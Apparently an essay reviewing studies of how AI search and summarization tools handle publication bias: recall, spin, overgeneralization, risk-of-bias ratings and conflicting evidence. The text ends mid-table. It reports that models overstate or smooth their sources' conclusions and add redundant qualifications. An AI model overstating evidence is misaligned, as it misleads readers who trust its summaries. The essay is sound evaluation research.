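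Tests with short lists of candidate papers may also understate the problem. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) changed only the gender of the authors' names and found that GPT-4o favoured papers with male names when the two groups were unequal in size. The gap widened as the list grew from 20 candidates to 48. If other preferences also grow with list length, they could matter more in a real search with hundreds of candidates.

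### Whether models prefer positive results

These experiments recorded the chosen papers' fame, topic or supposed authors, but not whether the papers reported a significant effect, so none of them measured a preference for positive results. A preference for prestigious papers would indirectly favor positive results if significant studies reach better-known journals and collect more citations. The human citation figures suggest that they do, at least in biomedicine. But the model experiments used mostly computer science papers, so multiplying the two effects would be guesswork.

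For *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the citation sentences from 1,746 conference papers on language processing and had six models write replacements, including the references. Another model then labelled each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or only mentioning it. Of the human sentences, 19% were contrasting, compared with 10.7% to 17.2% of the models' sentences. The models replaced 12.5% to 31.1% of contrasting sentences with supporting ones, and 3.6% to 7.6% of supporting sentences with contrasting ones. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search made almost no difference.

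This is good evidence of a friendlier tone, but a citation's tone doesn't indicate whether the cited study had positive results. For example, a sentence can cite a null trial to support the claim that a drug doesn't work. In these papers, "contrasting" also includes naming an older method that the new one beats. The models were given only the sentences on either side of the gap, the section heading and the paper's details, so they often had little information indicating that the author meant to disagree.

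In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how the ranking of search results affects which side of a question is supported by the studies that research agents read. These agents search in several rounds and use what they have found to decide what to look for next. The test used 200 questions from systematic reviews, with about 16 studies per question, each scored from −1 to +1 for which side it supported. Two open models searched for four rounds under different rankings of the same studies. The average score of the studies they read differed by 0.24 between a ranking with supporting studies first and one with opposing studies first.

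An agent's conclusion can therefore depend on which studies the search engine ranks first, even when the available evidence is identical. However, the two rankings were deliberately extreme, and the comparison doesn't show that real search engines put positive studies first. Many commercial tools may also be less affected. In *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search*, Tay reports that most academic "deep research" tools he examined ran fixed search steps and showed little of the adaptive behaviour their marketing implied.

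### What the tools can see

An AI search tool can't return a study that is missing from its index, however well it ranks results. According to the EPPI Centre, a British research group that develops methods for systematic reviews, three popular assistants, Elicit, Undermind and Consensus, all draw on Semantic Scholar, a free index of papers whose coverage varies between disciplines. Consensus also uses OpenAlex, a similar index. Because the three tools share a source, running the same question through all of them is more like repeating one search than doing three separate searches.

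Jinadu and colleagues note that tools such as Perplexity and Elicit rank papers by title, abstract and publication details, not by the full text. When a paper is behind a paywall, its abstract is usually still free to read, so the tool may also have to write its answer from the abstract alone.

Trial registries are the most useful source to add to a search to counter publication bias, because they include trials that never produced a paper. Elicit says its systematic review product searches the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov as well as PubMed, the main index of medical papers, its own collection of 138 million papers and any private databases the customer connects. It can gather up to 40,000 papers for one review. But a registry entry may contain no results, in which case it shows that a trial was registered but not what the trial found. The FDA reviews that revealed the missing antidepressant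 trials are not on Elicit's list of sources, so a user would have to add them.

Retracted papers create the opposite problem, because they may stay in the index after a journal has judged their results unreliable. The abstract usually stays online with the same embedding, so semantic search will rank it as before unless the tool checks for retraction notices. A model may also have learned the finding in training, before the retraction. *Dead Science Walking* argues that AI research systems without explicit access to retractions and null results are more likely to amplify a positive literature than to correct it, and describes this claim as qualitative. Retracted papers make a summary's estimate less reliable, but they would raise it only if they report larger effects than the other papers in the summary.

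### How much of the literature they find

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of relevant studies that a search returns. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Systematic Reviews*, an independent test from 2025, measured how many of the studies included in four published reviews Elicit could find. Elicit's recall averaged 37.9%, ranging from 25.5% to 69.2%, compared with 93.5% for the reviews' original searches. However, 39.6% of the papers Elicit returned were relevant, compared with 7.6% for the original searches. Elicit also found a few eligible studies that those searches had missed.

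Elicit's own figures for its newer system are far higher. In May 2026 the company reported that a single semantic search retrieved 95% of the included studies across 888 reviews by Cochrane, which is known for rigorous reviews of health evidence. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the product has changed since the independent test and the two tests used different reviews. Recall also rises with the number of results the tool is allowed to return.

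The choice of query may also make AI search look better than it would in ordinary use. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, which describes a similar test on Cochrane reviews, used the title of each finished review as the search query. Experts had refined those titles to state the exact treatment and condition, and few users will phrase a question so well.

Both kinds of test treat the experts' list of studies as complete, but it may not be. In the James Lind Library's *Citation bias*, Peter Gøtzsche points out that the 2017 review of citation bias missed his 1987 paper on the subject, even though the paper had "reference bias" in its title and three of the studies in the review cited it. Recall against a Cochrane review also doesn't count any unpublished trials that a tool finds but the reviewers missed, so a tool could score 100% and still inherit all of the review's publication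 bias.

High recall limits how much a search can add to that bias. With 95% recall, a tool would miss about two of the 34 published studies in the example. Even if both had null results, the average would rise only from 0.32 to 0.33, a bias ratio of about 1.1. With 38% recall, the tool would return about 13 studies. The average would stay near 0.32 if the tool missed studies at random, but it would be about 0.50 if all 13 had significant results. High recall also stops limiting the bias if the search finds 32 studies but the model bases its answer on only ten of them.

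Cochrane reviews usually report the result of each study they include, so anyone with the search output from these tests could calculate recall separately for significant and null studies. No published evaluation appears to have done this. Clearly lower recall for null studies would be direct evidence that AI search amplifies publication bias.

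## How models read a single study

Once an assistant has chosen its papers, its model has to identify what each one found. Even after a fair search, the model can misread a null result as positive because authors often put a favourable spin on their results. They may deliberately or carelessly leave out or demote the outcome that failed, treat a non-significant difference as a benefit, or extend a result to patients they did not study.

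Spin is common in the abstracts that AI tools rely on. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites manual audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found it in 35% of 71 trials. Most of the trials with spin used optimistic language, such as calling a non-significant result "encouraging".

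### One trial in two versions

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the abstract of a 2002 trial in 400 women with advanced breast cancer, replacing the drug names with "treatment A" and "comparator B". The main outcome was the time until the cancer progressed. The hazard ratio, which is the rate of progression on A divided by the rate on B, was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. This is a null result, since A could plausibly have cut the rate by 26% or raised it by 14%.

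The paper concluded that A was "at least as effective" as B, "with efficacy end points slightly favoring treatment A". It also reported that responses lasted a median of 19.0 months on A and 10.8 on B. But that comparison covers only the patients who responded, 17.5% of each group, so it is not a randomized comparison.

Boutron and colleagues had rewritten the abstract without spin for an earlier experiment on human readers. Their version keeps the hazard ratio but concludes that A "was not more effective" than B. It drops the figures of 19.0 and 10.8 months, and adds the death rates (35.4% on A, 33.5% on B) and another null outcome. Its conclusion is still a little too firm, because the confidence interval is compatible with a modest benefit. But both versions give the same main result, so a careful reader should form much the same view of the drug from either.

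### How far spin moves the models

Boutron and colleagues prepared 30 such pairs, all from cancer trials with null main outcomes. Yun and colleagues gave the 60 abstracts to 22 models and had them answer five questions on a scale from 0 to 10: whether the treatment would benefit patients, how rigorous the study was, how important it was, whether the full article would be interesting to read, and whether another trial would be interesting to run.

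Human experts had rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher when they read the spun version. The 22 models rated it 3.38 points higher on average, and every model showed a larger increase than the experts had. The experts had also rated the spun trials as less rigorous and less important, which suggests that some of them were suspicious.

Many of the models could recognize spin when asked directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of the abstracts correctly and GPT-4o mini 85%, but the average across models was 67%, and some models gave the same answer every time. Even the models that scored above 80% were generally more susceptible to spin than the experts. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, Perlis (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its types, and the model reached 95.8% accuracy on the same 60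 abstracts.

Yun and colleagues then tested 150 spun abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research against neutral versions that GPT-4o wrote. The average gap fell to 1.99 points, perhaps because GPT-4o removed spin less thoroughly than the human editors did. No experts rated these abstracts.

Spin changed the models' ratings of benefit more than the experts', but these gaps can't be converted into a bias ratio because the ratings don't show how large an effect the models would have reported.

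### Spin in plain-language summaries

Yun and colleagues also asked each model to explain the cancer abstracts in language a fifth grader could understand. Three models then rated the treatments from these summaries alone. They rated benefit 2.47 to 4.32 points higher, depending on the rater, when the summaries came from spun abstracts rather than neutral ones. These gaps closely match those for the original abstracts, so the summaries seem to have inherited the spin without adding much. However, the raters were susceptible to spin, and no patients or other lay readers took part.

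### Why detecting spin differs from allowing for it

Three changes to the prompt reduced the effect on the cancer abstracts. Two told the model whether the abstract contained spin, one using the correct label and the other using the model's own earlier judgment. The third asked the model to look for spin and then rate the treatment in the same answer.

| Prompt | Gap in rated benefit, cancer abstracts | Gap, other specialties |
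|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Rating, given the model's own verdict on spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Rating, given the correct label | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Check for spin, then rate | 1.14 | some reduction |
| Human experts | 0.71 | not tested |

A likely explanation is that a model has to compare an abstract's wording with its numbers to detect spin, but not to rate a treatment's benefit. Favourable wording is usually a reasonable clue to benefit, since abstracts of successful trials use it too. When the model checks for spin first, its verdict becomes part of the text it uses to produce the rating. The prompts in all three cases also told the model to be more sceptical of spun abstracts, so recognising spin may not explain the whole improvement.

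The original prompt called for a score with no explanation, which left little room for such a check. An ordinary request to summarize a paper doesn't call for a check either. The newest models in the experiment, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, date from 2024. Current models often reason at length before they answer and might check unprompted, but no published study appears to have repeated the experiment on them. The size of the gap is therefore not an estimate for today's tools.

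### Conclusions without the results

Models do much better when asked a narrower question. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three OpenAI models could tell if each of 250 cancer trials had met its main outcome, which 104 had not. Given the title and full abstract, GPT-o1 was right 97% of the time, and its reported precision implies that it misclassified about three of the 104 negative trials as positive.

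Given only the conclusions, GPT-o1 got about 12 wrong. The researchers examined ten trials that it got wrong from the conclusions but right from the full abstract. Six of those conclusions never mentioned the main outcome, one reported an improvement in a subgroup, and one mixed the main outcome with secondary ones. The other two correctly named the control as the better treatment, so they weren't spin, but GPT-o1 apparently mistook the control for the treatment being tested.

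Abstracts may also sound more certain than the papers they introduce. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used a model to rate how strongly authors stated their main claim in different parts of thousands of articles from eight journals. The claim was weakest in the discussion section in six of the journals, the exceptions being the humanities and social science journals. The model had access to the whole article and no human checked its ratings, so this is only indirect evidence about summaries written from abstracts.

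### Claims broader than the study

A summary can also get a study's result right but apply it too widely. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. A conclusion counted as broad if it dropped the limits on who was studied, changed the result from past to present tense, or recommended an action. For example, one abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on specified treatments. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

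The table gives the share of texts with a broad conclusion, for 100 medical abstracts and their summaries.

| | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The study's headline rates of overgeneralization for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA are 26% to 73%, after subtracting the 20% for the original abstracts. Asking for accuracy made those three models overgeneralize more. Across the study, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, and only Claude improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might have made them more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it, but they did not test this.

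In a separate comparison using 100 full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the summaries that experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.

Some of these changes are harmless, and not all of them favour positive results. In one example from the study, the finding that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats became a claim that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which overgeneralizes a null result. But because most published results are positive, broader wording will mostly make positive findings sound more settled, an effect the bias ratio would not detect.

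### What newer models do

No direct repeat of this study on 2026 models appears to exist either, but two related studies suggest that the results would now be different. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-4o softened 15% of the claims and retracted 0.2%, while GPT-6 Astra softened 38% and retracted 7.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 softened only 12%, so not all new models soften claims more than GPT-4o did.

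This caution depended on the request. Models asked only to polish the text added almost no qualifications. When asked for scientific accuracy, GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many qualifications as when asked to make the text withstand peer review, so asking for accuracy now produces more caution in at least some models. This doesn't show that the older result has reversed, though, because revising a paragraph is a different task from summarizing a paper.

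Two PhD students checked some of GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers. They agreed that 18 were retractions. Both judged 13 of these warranted and one unnecessary. The added qualifications were less useful. Of 60 qualifications from three models, both students judged 36 redundant and 16 warranted.

AI-written reports still overstate what their sources show. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, used language models to compare the main conclusions of such reports with the documents they cited. About a quarter of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol were materially overstated, compared with about half of those from Claude Opus 5.5 and at least 85% from Gemini Deep Research. These reports combine many sources, so some of the overstatement may come from how the models combine sources rather than how they read each one.

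The differences between systems are a reason not to treat "AI" as one thing here. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts on AI evaluation overgeneralize by turning a finding about a particular model into a claim about AI in general.

### Judging the quality of a study

A careful reader also asks whether the study was sound. Systematic reviewers check this with risk-of-bias tools, and the most widely used come from Cochrane. The current one for randomized trials, RoB 2, covers five areas: how researchers assigned the treatments, whether participants received them as planned, whether data are missing, how researchers measured the outcome, and whether they selected the reported result from several. Reviewers answer questions in each area, and fixed rules turn the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The overall rating is generally the worst rating in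 any area.

*Measuring Risk of Bias in Biomedical Reports* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested the leading models of that year on an earlier version of the RoB 2 tool and found that they fell well short of experts. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings by four models from 2025 with published human ratings of 200 trials. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.27 to 0.39 for the older tool and only 0.06 to 0.13 for RoB 2.

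Those figures are low partly because the models are compared with expert ratings that other experts don't reproduce. *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* (Sahu, 2026) cites a study in which experienced reviewers using RoB 2 reached a kappa of only 0.16 with one another.

The models in Nyrhi and colleagues' study reported concerns more often than the human reviewers did. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also tended to apply a reporting checklist more strictly than junior reviewers. Models can therefore be too harsh when asked to look for flaws, even though spin sways them when they aren't asked.

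A model can find the relevant facts in a study and still misjudge it. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the questions in the RoB 2 risk-of-bias tool for 40 trials and also rate each area directly. For 20 of the trials, one area was whether participants kept to their treatment, and the model's direct ratings there matched those of human reviewers 55% of the time. When the researchers instead applied the tool's rules to the model's own answers, the match rose to 95%. The reviewers had rated 19 of the 20 trials as high risk, so always answering "high" would also have scored 95%. Even so, the model often chose a different rating from the one its own answers implied.

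Newer models still do this. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models' ratings followed from their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified which questions applied to a trial 98.9% of the time, but was consistent from start to finish in only 45.1% of cases. Much of that drop comes from the area covering whether participants received the treatment as planned, where its rating matched its answers only 58% of the time. Multiplying its consistency rates for all five areas gives about 47%, close to the measured 45.1%.

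In a separate test on the older tool, when models found the right passage, they still drew the wrong conclusion from it 19% to 40% of the time. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* reports a similar problem with GPT-5-mini. The model matched the expert rating in 64.5% of cases when given passages that people had selected, while human reviewers matched it in at least 87.5%. A tool can avoid some of these errors by having the model answer the detailed questions and leaving the final rating to ordinary software.

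### Noticing a switched outcome

Outcome switching is a form of selective reporting in which researchers replace the planned main outcome with another one in the published article. To detect it, a reader has to find the registered plan and decide whether the two outcomes are the same. That comparison can be hard. For example, "glycaemic control" fairly describes a planned blood sugar measure called HbA1c, but "pain" does not fully report a planned outcome that combined pain and knee movement.

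Ajdovec and colleagues tested this matching step on 2,496 pairs of outcomes. Three small open models voting together were right 90% of the time, while always answering "different" would have been right 79% of the time. Older models trained specifically for the task did better than the three small models. The study didn't include any large current models.

A model's score for assessing selective reporting with RoB 2, a tool for judging risk of bias in trials, can overstate its ability to detect the problem. In Huang, Lai and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the human reviewers in 93.8% of cases, but the reviewers had read only the article, not the trial's protocol. They could not have noticed a departure from the protocol that the article concealed, so the model's agreement with them is not evidence that it would have noticed one.

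The models in Nyrhi and colleagues' study had the protocol for some trials. For the others, they failed to retrieve publicly available protocols, even when prompted to and after correctly identifying the registration number. The researchers used the basic chat versions with no extra features turned on, so an assistant with registry access might do better.

A detected outcome switch still needs interpretation. In an example from Wang and colleagues, researchers planned to detect a parasitic infection with an antibody test at 6 and 12 months, found the test unreliable, and used a skin test at 18 months instead. Cochrane's reviewers rated the trial as high risk for selective reporting, although the stated reason was practical and may have been sincere.

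None of these studies measured whether a model mentions a switch without being asked. Researchers could test this by giving current models an article and its registry entry, asking for an ordinary summary, and counting how often the summary reports that the main outcome changed.

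## How models weigh studies that disagree

An assistant that has found the right papers and read each one correctly still has to combine their results. In the example of 100 studies, 34 were published, half with significant results and half without. A model that forms an overall impression instead of using a formula could easily conclude that the evidence is evenly split, although all 34 studies measured the same true effect.

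### Why counting papers misleads

Vote counting means comparing the number of studies that found a significant effect with the number that did not, and siding with the majority. It ignores the size and precision of each study's estimate. *Why vote-counting is bad* gives the example of three studies that all put an effect at 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Only one is significant, so a vote counter would call the evidence inconsistent, with most studies finding nothing, even though the estimates are similar and one of the non-significant studies found a larger effect than the significant one. A vote counter therefore becomes less confident after seeing all three studies than after seeing the first, when their agreement should increase confidence.

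More studies can make the problem worse. In the running example, the treatment works, but each study has only a 17% chance of a significant result. If three teams test it, the chance that most of them get a significant result is about 8%. With ten teams, it falls to 0.3%, though a meta-analysis of the same ten studies would detect the effect almost 90% of the time. Cochrane therefore tells reviewers not to count studies by significance. When they can't pool the effects, it allows them to count how many studies point in each direction, significant or not. About 84 of the 100 studies in the example point towards a benefit.

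Publication bias changes the result of a vote count but doesn't make the method sounder. Across all 100 studies, the vote is 83 to 17 against the treatment. Among the published studies it is tied, and if significant results were ten times as likely to be published as others, it would be about 17 to 8 in the treatment's favor. That result would be correct, but strong enough publication bias can also produce a majority for a treatment that does nothing.

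### What agreement is worth in a filtered literature

Agreement between independent studies normally strengthens a conclusion, because chance alone would rarely produce it. Agreement is much weaker evidence when studies that disagree were less likely to be published. The table shows how much weaker by comparing a treatment with a true effect of 0.20 to one with no effect, for which about 2.5% of studies will still find a significant benefit by chance. The last column divides the share of papers with significant results in the first case by the share in the second. This ratio is the factor by which one significant paper should raise a reader's odds that the treatment works.

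| Chance of publication for significant results, relative to others | Significant share of papers, true effect 0.20 | Significant share of papers, no effect | Increase in odds from one significant paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 17% | 2.5% | 6.7 times |
| 5 times | 50% | 11% | 4.4 times |
| 10 times | 67% | 20% | 3.3 times |
| 100 times | 95% | 72% | 1.3 times |

These factors multiply, so without a filter, five significant papers in a row would raise the odds by a factor of about 14,000. With the strongest filter in the table, which is close to what Briggs and colleagues consider realistic for political science, the factor would be only about 4. The calculation uses only whether each paper was significant and assumes that the number of published papers is uninformative.

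The same filter makes a published null result more informative. In the bottom row, null results make up 28% of the papers on a useless treatment but only 5% of the papers on one that works. A single null paper should therefore cut the odds that the treatment works by a factor of 6, compared with 1.2 when there is no filter. Vote counting would instead go with the majority of papers. The factor of 6 holds only if all null results face the same filter, and a null result that contradicts a famous claim may be easier to publish than most.

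When publication bias has heavily filtered a literature, few of the published studies disagree. To correct for the bias, a model would have to discount studies that agree, which is harder than choosing between studies that conflict. Most experiments on how models weigh evidence test the easier task.

### Scepticism towards weak studies

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models reach the same conclusions as expert reviewers when given the same studies. Its benchmark, MedEvidence, contains 284 questions drawn from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks how an outcome compares between two treatments. A model can answer that the outcome is higher, lower or the same with the first treatment, that the effect is uncertain, or that the data are insufficient. The researchers supplied the studies behind each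 conclusion, as full text where freely available and otherwise as abstracts, so the models did not have to search for them.

The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60%. The models did worst when the reviewers had called an effect uncertain, often choosing a more definite answer that seemed plausible. They also did worse when the reviewers had rated the evidence as less certain. Prompting the models to summarize each study's design and participants and to grade the evidence did not remove this pattern. Versions of the models with extra medical training were no better than the originals, and most were worse.

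Polzak and colleagues also had DeepSeek V3 answer each question from one study at a time. Given all the studies together, it was right on 92% of the questions where every study on its own had led it to the reviewers' answer, and on 41% of those where none had. The researchers conclude that models, unlike experts, fail to doubt weak findings. That may be true, but the comparison is partly circular because the same model judged the single studies and the full set. The second group therefore includes questions whose studies the model misread.

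Some of the gap may also come from a form of vote counting. Several small trials can each fall short of significance and still show a clear effect when reviewers pool them. No single trial would then match the reviewers' conclusion, and a model that counted how many trials were significant would miss the effect.

The scoring is also debatable in places. The researchers labelled a conclusion "no difference" if the review reported "no significant difference", which can describe a result with a very wide confidence interval. A model that called such an effect uncertain would be marked wrong, although its answer might be better. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 37% is a poor guide to current tools.

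### Order and expectation

When two documents conflict, a model's answer can depend on which one comes first. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, gave six small open models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it. The models averaged 82.5% accuracy when the supporting page came first and 71.4% when it came second. Reversing the order changed 11% to 25% of answers, depending on the model.

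Conflicting evidence didn't reliably make the models less certain either. Four of the six became more confident when the researchers started with only the incorrect page and then added the correct one before it. This can be reasonable, since the correct page may have confirmed what the model had learned in training. But that doesn't justify the order effect. Because of this effect, a search tool that ranks papers with significant results first could skew a summary even if it also returns every paper with null results. Large current models may be less sensitive to order than these small ones, and web pages are easier to dismiss than trials.

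A model's expectations can also outweigh the evidence it is given. Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, tested this with a puzzle about twelve laboratories that repeat some of one another's experiments. A copying accident has reversed every result in some laboratories' records, so increases appear as decreases, and the model has to work out which laboratories were affected. If two laboratories report the same direction for a shared experiment, the accident reversed both records or neither. If they report opposite directions, it reversed exactly one.

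Each puzzle has 24 constraints, made up of 22 such comparisons and the known status of two laboratories. The researchers made the evidence slightly inconsistent, so no answer fits all 24. The best answer fits 23, a rival fits 22, and no other answer fits more than 21. They then presented the same 48 puzzles in different ways. In one version, the rival answer agreed better with what biologists would expect the experiments to show. The table gives the share of puzzles in which each model found the best-supported answer.

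| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare logical constraints | 90% | 96% |
| Scientific prose, no biological favourite | 77% | 79% |
| Scientific prose, rival answer fits expected biology | 65% | 27% |
| The same prose, with a request to formalize the problem | 88% | 44% |
| The same request, plus a sentence saying the experiments were paired | 85% | 92% |

Claude chose the rival answer in 34 of the 48 puzzles when the biological favourite was present, but only once when it was absent. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers changed so little that the difference could be chance. Claude could clearly handle the logic, since it solved nearly all the bare puzzles and regained most of its accuracy when given one sentence about the experimental design. It seems to have gone wrong earlier, when deciding which reports to compare.

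Choosing the expected answer may be scientifically reasonable. It satisfies only one fewer constraint than the answer that best fits the constraints, and it agrees with the expected biology in 15 to 21 more of the 44 reports. A biologist with good reasons for those expectations might choose it too, and Zeevi and colleagues do not claim that following the constraints is more scientifically correct. The expectations in this experiment came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and no one checked them independently.

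In a real field, a model's expectations come largely from published results. If those results are filtered, the model may discount the study that should have corrected those expectations. The experiment makes this more plausible but doesn't test it, because every report in the puzzles describes an increase or a decrease rather than a null result.

### How far one result should move a forecast

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) measures how models revise their probability estimates as evidence arrives. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains about 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as a claim that a drug increases the activity of a gene in a type of cancer cell. A model is given up to 16 results from related experiments and estimates the probability that a withheld experiment supports the hypothesis. The questions cover drug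 effects, the effects of disabling genes, and published links between genetic variants and traits.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave a supported hypothesis a higher probability than an unsupported one about 75% and 74% of the time, respectively. But their probabilities were generally too low. Their Brier scores (the average squared error of the forecasts, where lower is better) were 0.277 and 0.288, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

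Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, but that is misleading because a model that gives a hypothesis a 10% chance is quite confident that it is false. The low forecasts may also reflect realistic knowledge of how rarely such hypotheses are supported. Only about 9% of the drug results and 10% of the gene results in the original data were positive, but the researchers selected hypotheses so that half would be supported. On the genetic questions, which come from a catalogue of almost exclusively significant associations, the average gap between Claude's probabilities and the actual frequencies was 0.08, compared with 0.33 for the drug questions and 0.31 for the gene questions.

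A model would behave roughly this way if it had learned that most experiments of these kinds find no effect. This is some evidence that training on published successes doesn't make models predict success everywhere. The explanation is probably incomplete, though, because telling the models to start from 50% improved their probabilities only modestly and made them worse at ranking hypotheses.

The models also overreacted to individual results. The researchers compared how far each new result moved a model's odds with how far the outcomes justified moving them, on a logarithmic scale where a slope of 1 means the changes were the right size and a lower slope means they were too large. Every model scored below 1. The lowest score was 0.13, for an open Qwen3 model answering without reasoning, and Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 0.13 and 0.89. With a slope of 0.13, when a result leads the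 model to multiply its odds by 10, the outcomes justify multiplying them by only 10^0.13, or about 1.3. Starting from a 10% chance, the model would move to 53% when it should move to 13%. Random variation between a model's answers makes the overreaction look somewhat larger than it is.

A model can therefore start out too pessimistic and still adjust its estimate too much after a positive result. Overreaction is especially harmful in a literature filtered by publication bias, where a significant result justifies a smaller change than it would in a complete literature. These models didn't have to account for that difference because the benchmark's evidence includes ordinary null results.

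Training the Qwen3 model with a reward for accurate probabilities cut the average gap between its forecasts and the actual frequencies from 0.31 to 0.03. A related version was also better calibrated in an area left out of its training, but hardly better at telling true hypotheses from false ones there. Good calibration on a balanced test doesn't guarantee good calibration on published papers, which have a different share of positive results.

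### Taking a side or listing both

A written summary doesn't have to include a probability, so a model can avoid weighing the evidence by describing both sides. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* that models often do this. Their benchmark has 3,602 questions, each with two to four PubMed abstracts. In 780 of them, the studies reach opposing conclusions that differences in their methods or subjects don't explain. Expert reviewers chose the better-supported conclusion, for example by preferring a randomized trial to preliminary work, and kept only questions where the choice was clear.

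The researchers told eight models that the studies conflicted and instructed them to choose the best-supported conclusion. The models still rarely agreed with the reviewers, with rates ranging from 4% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to 34% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and 19% for GPT-6.1 Terra. On questions where the studies didn't conflict, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash each agreed with the reviewers at least 92% of the time.

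An automated analysis of the 5,376 failures found that 69% of the answers gave no main conclusion, while fewer than 2% misinterpreted the evidence. In one case, the abstracts disagreed about whether a gene variant affects the risk of colorectal cancer. The Qwen model only listed the opposing studies. Gemini identified one of the sources as a meta-analysis and used it to conclude that the variant lowers the risk. But in 42% of Gemini's own failures, it chose a conclusion that one of the abstracts supported but the reviewers had not preferred.

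When asked only to classify the evidence, the models recognized about half of these conflicts. They attributed 35% to differences between the studies, such as the type of cell or patient. A model could dismiss a null trial this way, because it can almost always find some difference in dose or patients that seems to explain the result.

The low agreement probably understates what the models can do. The researchers turned reasoning off for GPT-6.1 Terra and the Qwen models and kept it minimal for Gemini, although reasoning might help models weigh studies. Some of the reviewers' choices are also debatable. In one question, rat studies disagreed about whether a heart hormone stimulates or inhibits the release of a kidney enzyme. The reviewers chose inhibition, but a physiologist who had read only the abstracts might reasonably have declined to choose. The reviewers also started with answers nominated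 by a formula that slightly favored papers in high-impact journals, which could introduce some prestige bias into the answer key.

Longer answers seem to have the opposite problem. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, developed a way to measure how often a report states a disputed claim as fact. A model first splits the report into single claims and labels every source as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each one. A claim is conflicted if at least one source supports it and at least one contradicts it. Older measures would usually count such a claim as correct, because they require only one supporting source. A second score gives the average balance of the evidence:

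conflict ratio = contradicting sources ÷ (supporting sources + contradicting sources)

The researchers had three models write short reports on 100 contested topics, such as whether endless scrolling is good web design. Between 51% and 54% of the claims were conflicted. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and mention disagreements made little difference, with 50% to 56% of claims still conflicted. The measure itself may be part of the reason. If a report attributes opposite views to two sources, the software may split the sentence into two claims and count both as conflicted, even though the report is balanced.

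The conflict ratio also shares vote counting's weakness of giving a tiny study the same weight as a large one. If the labelling model treats null results as contradictions, the claim that the treatment in the running example works would have a ratio of 0.5, even though all 34 published studies measured the same effect. If no null study had been published, no source would contradict the claim, and a confident summary of a completely one-sided literature would score perfectly.

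Pointing out conflicts can still improve answers. When Liu and colleagues showed four models the conflicts in their sources and let them answer again, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions rose by 1 to 4 percentage points. But counting sources can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, one model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. It then switched to a wrong answer because several seemingly authoritative pages contradicted the first one.

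### Why some tests find overconfidence and others find hedging

The results look contradictory partly because the tests ask for different kinds of answers and penalize different mistakes.

| Test | Form of the answer | What lowers the score | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
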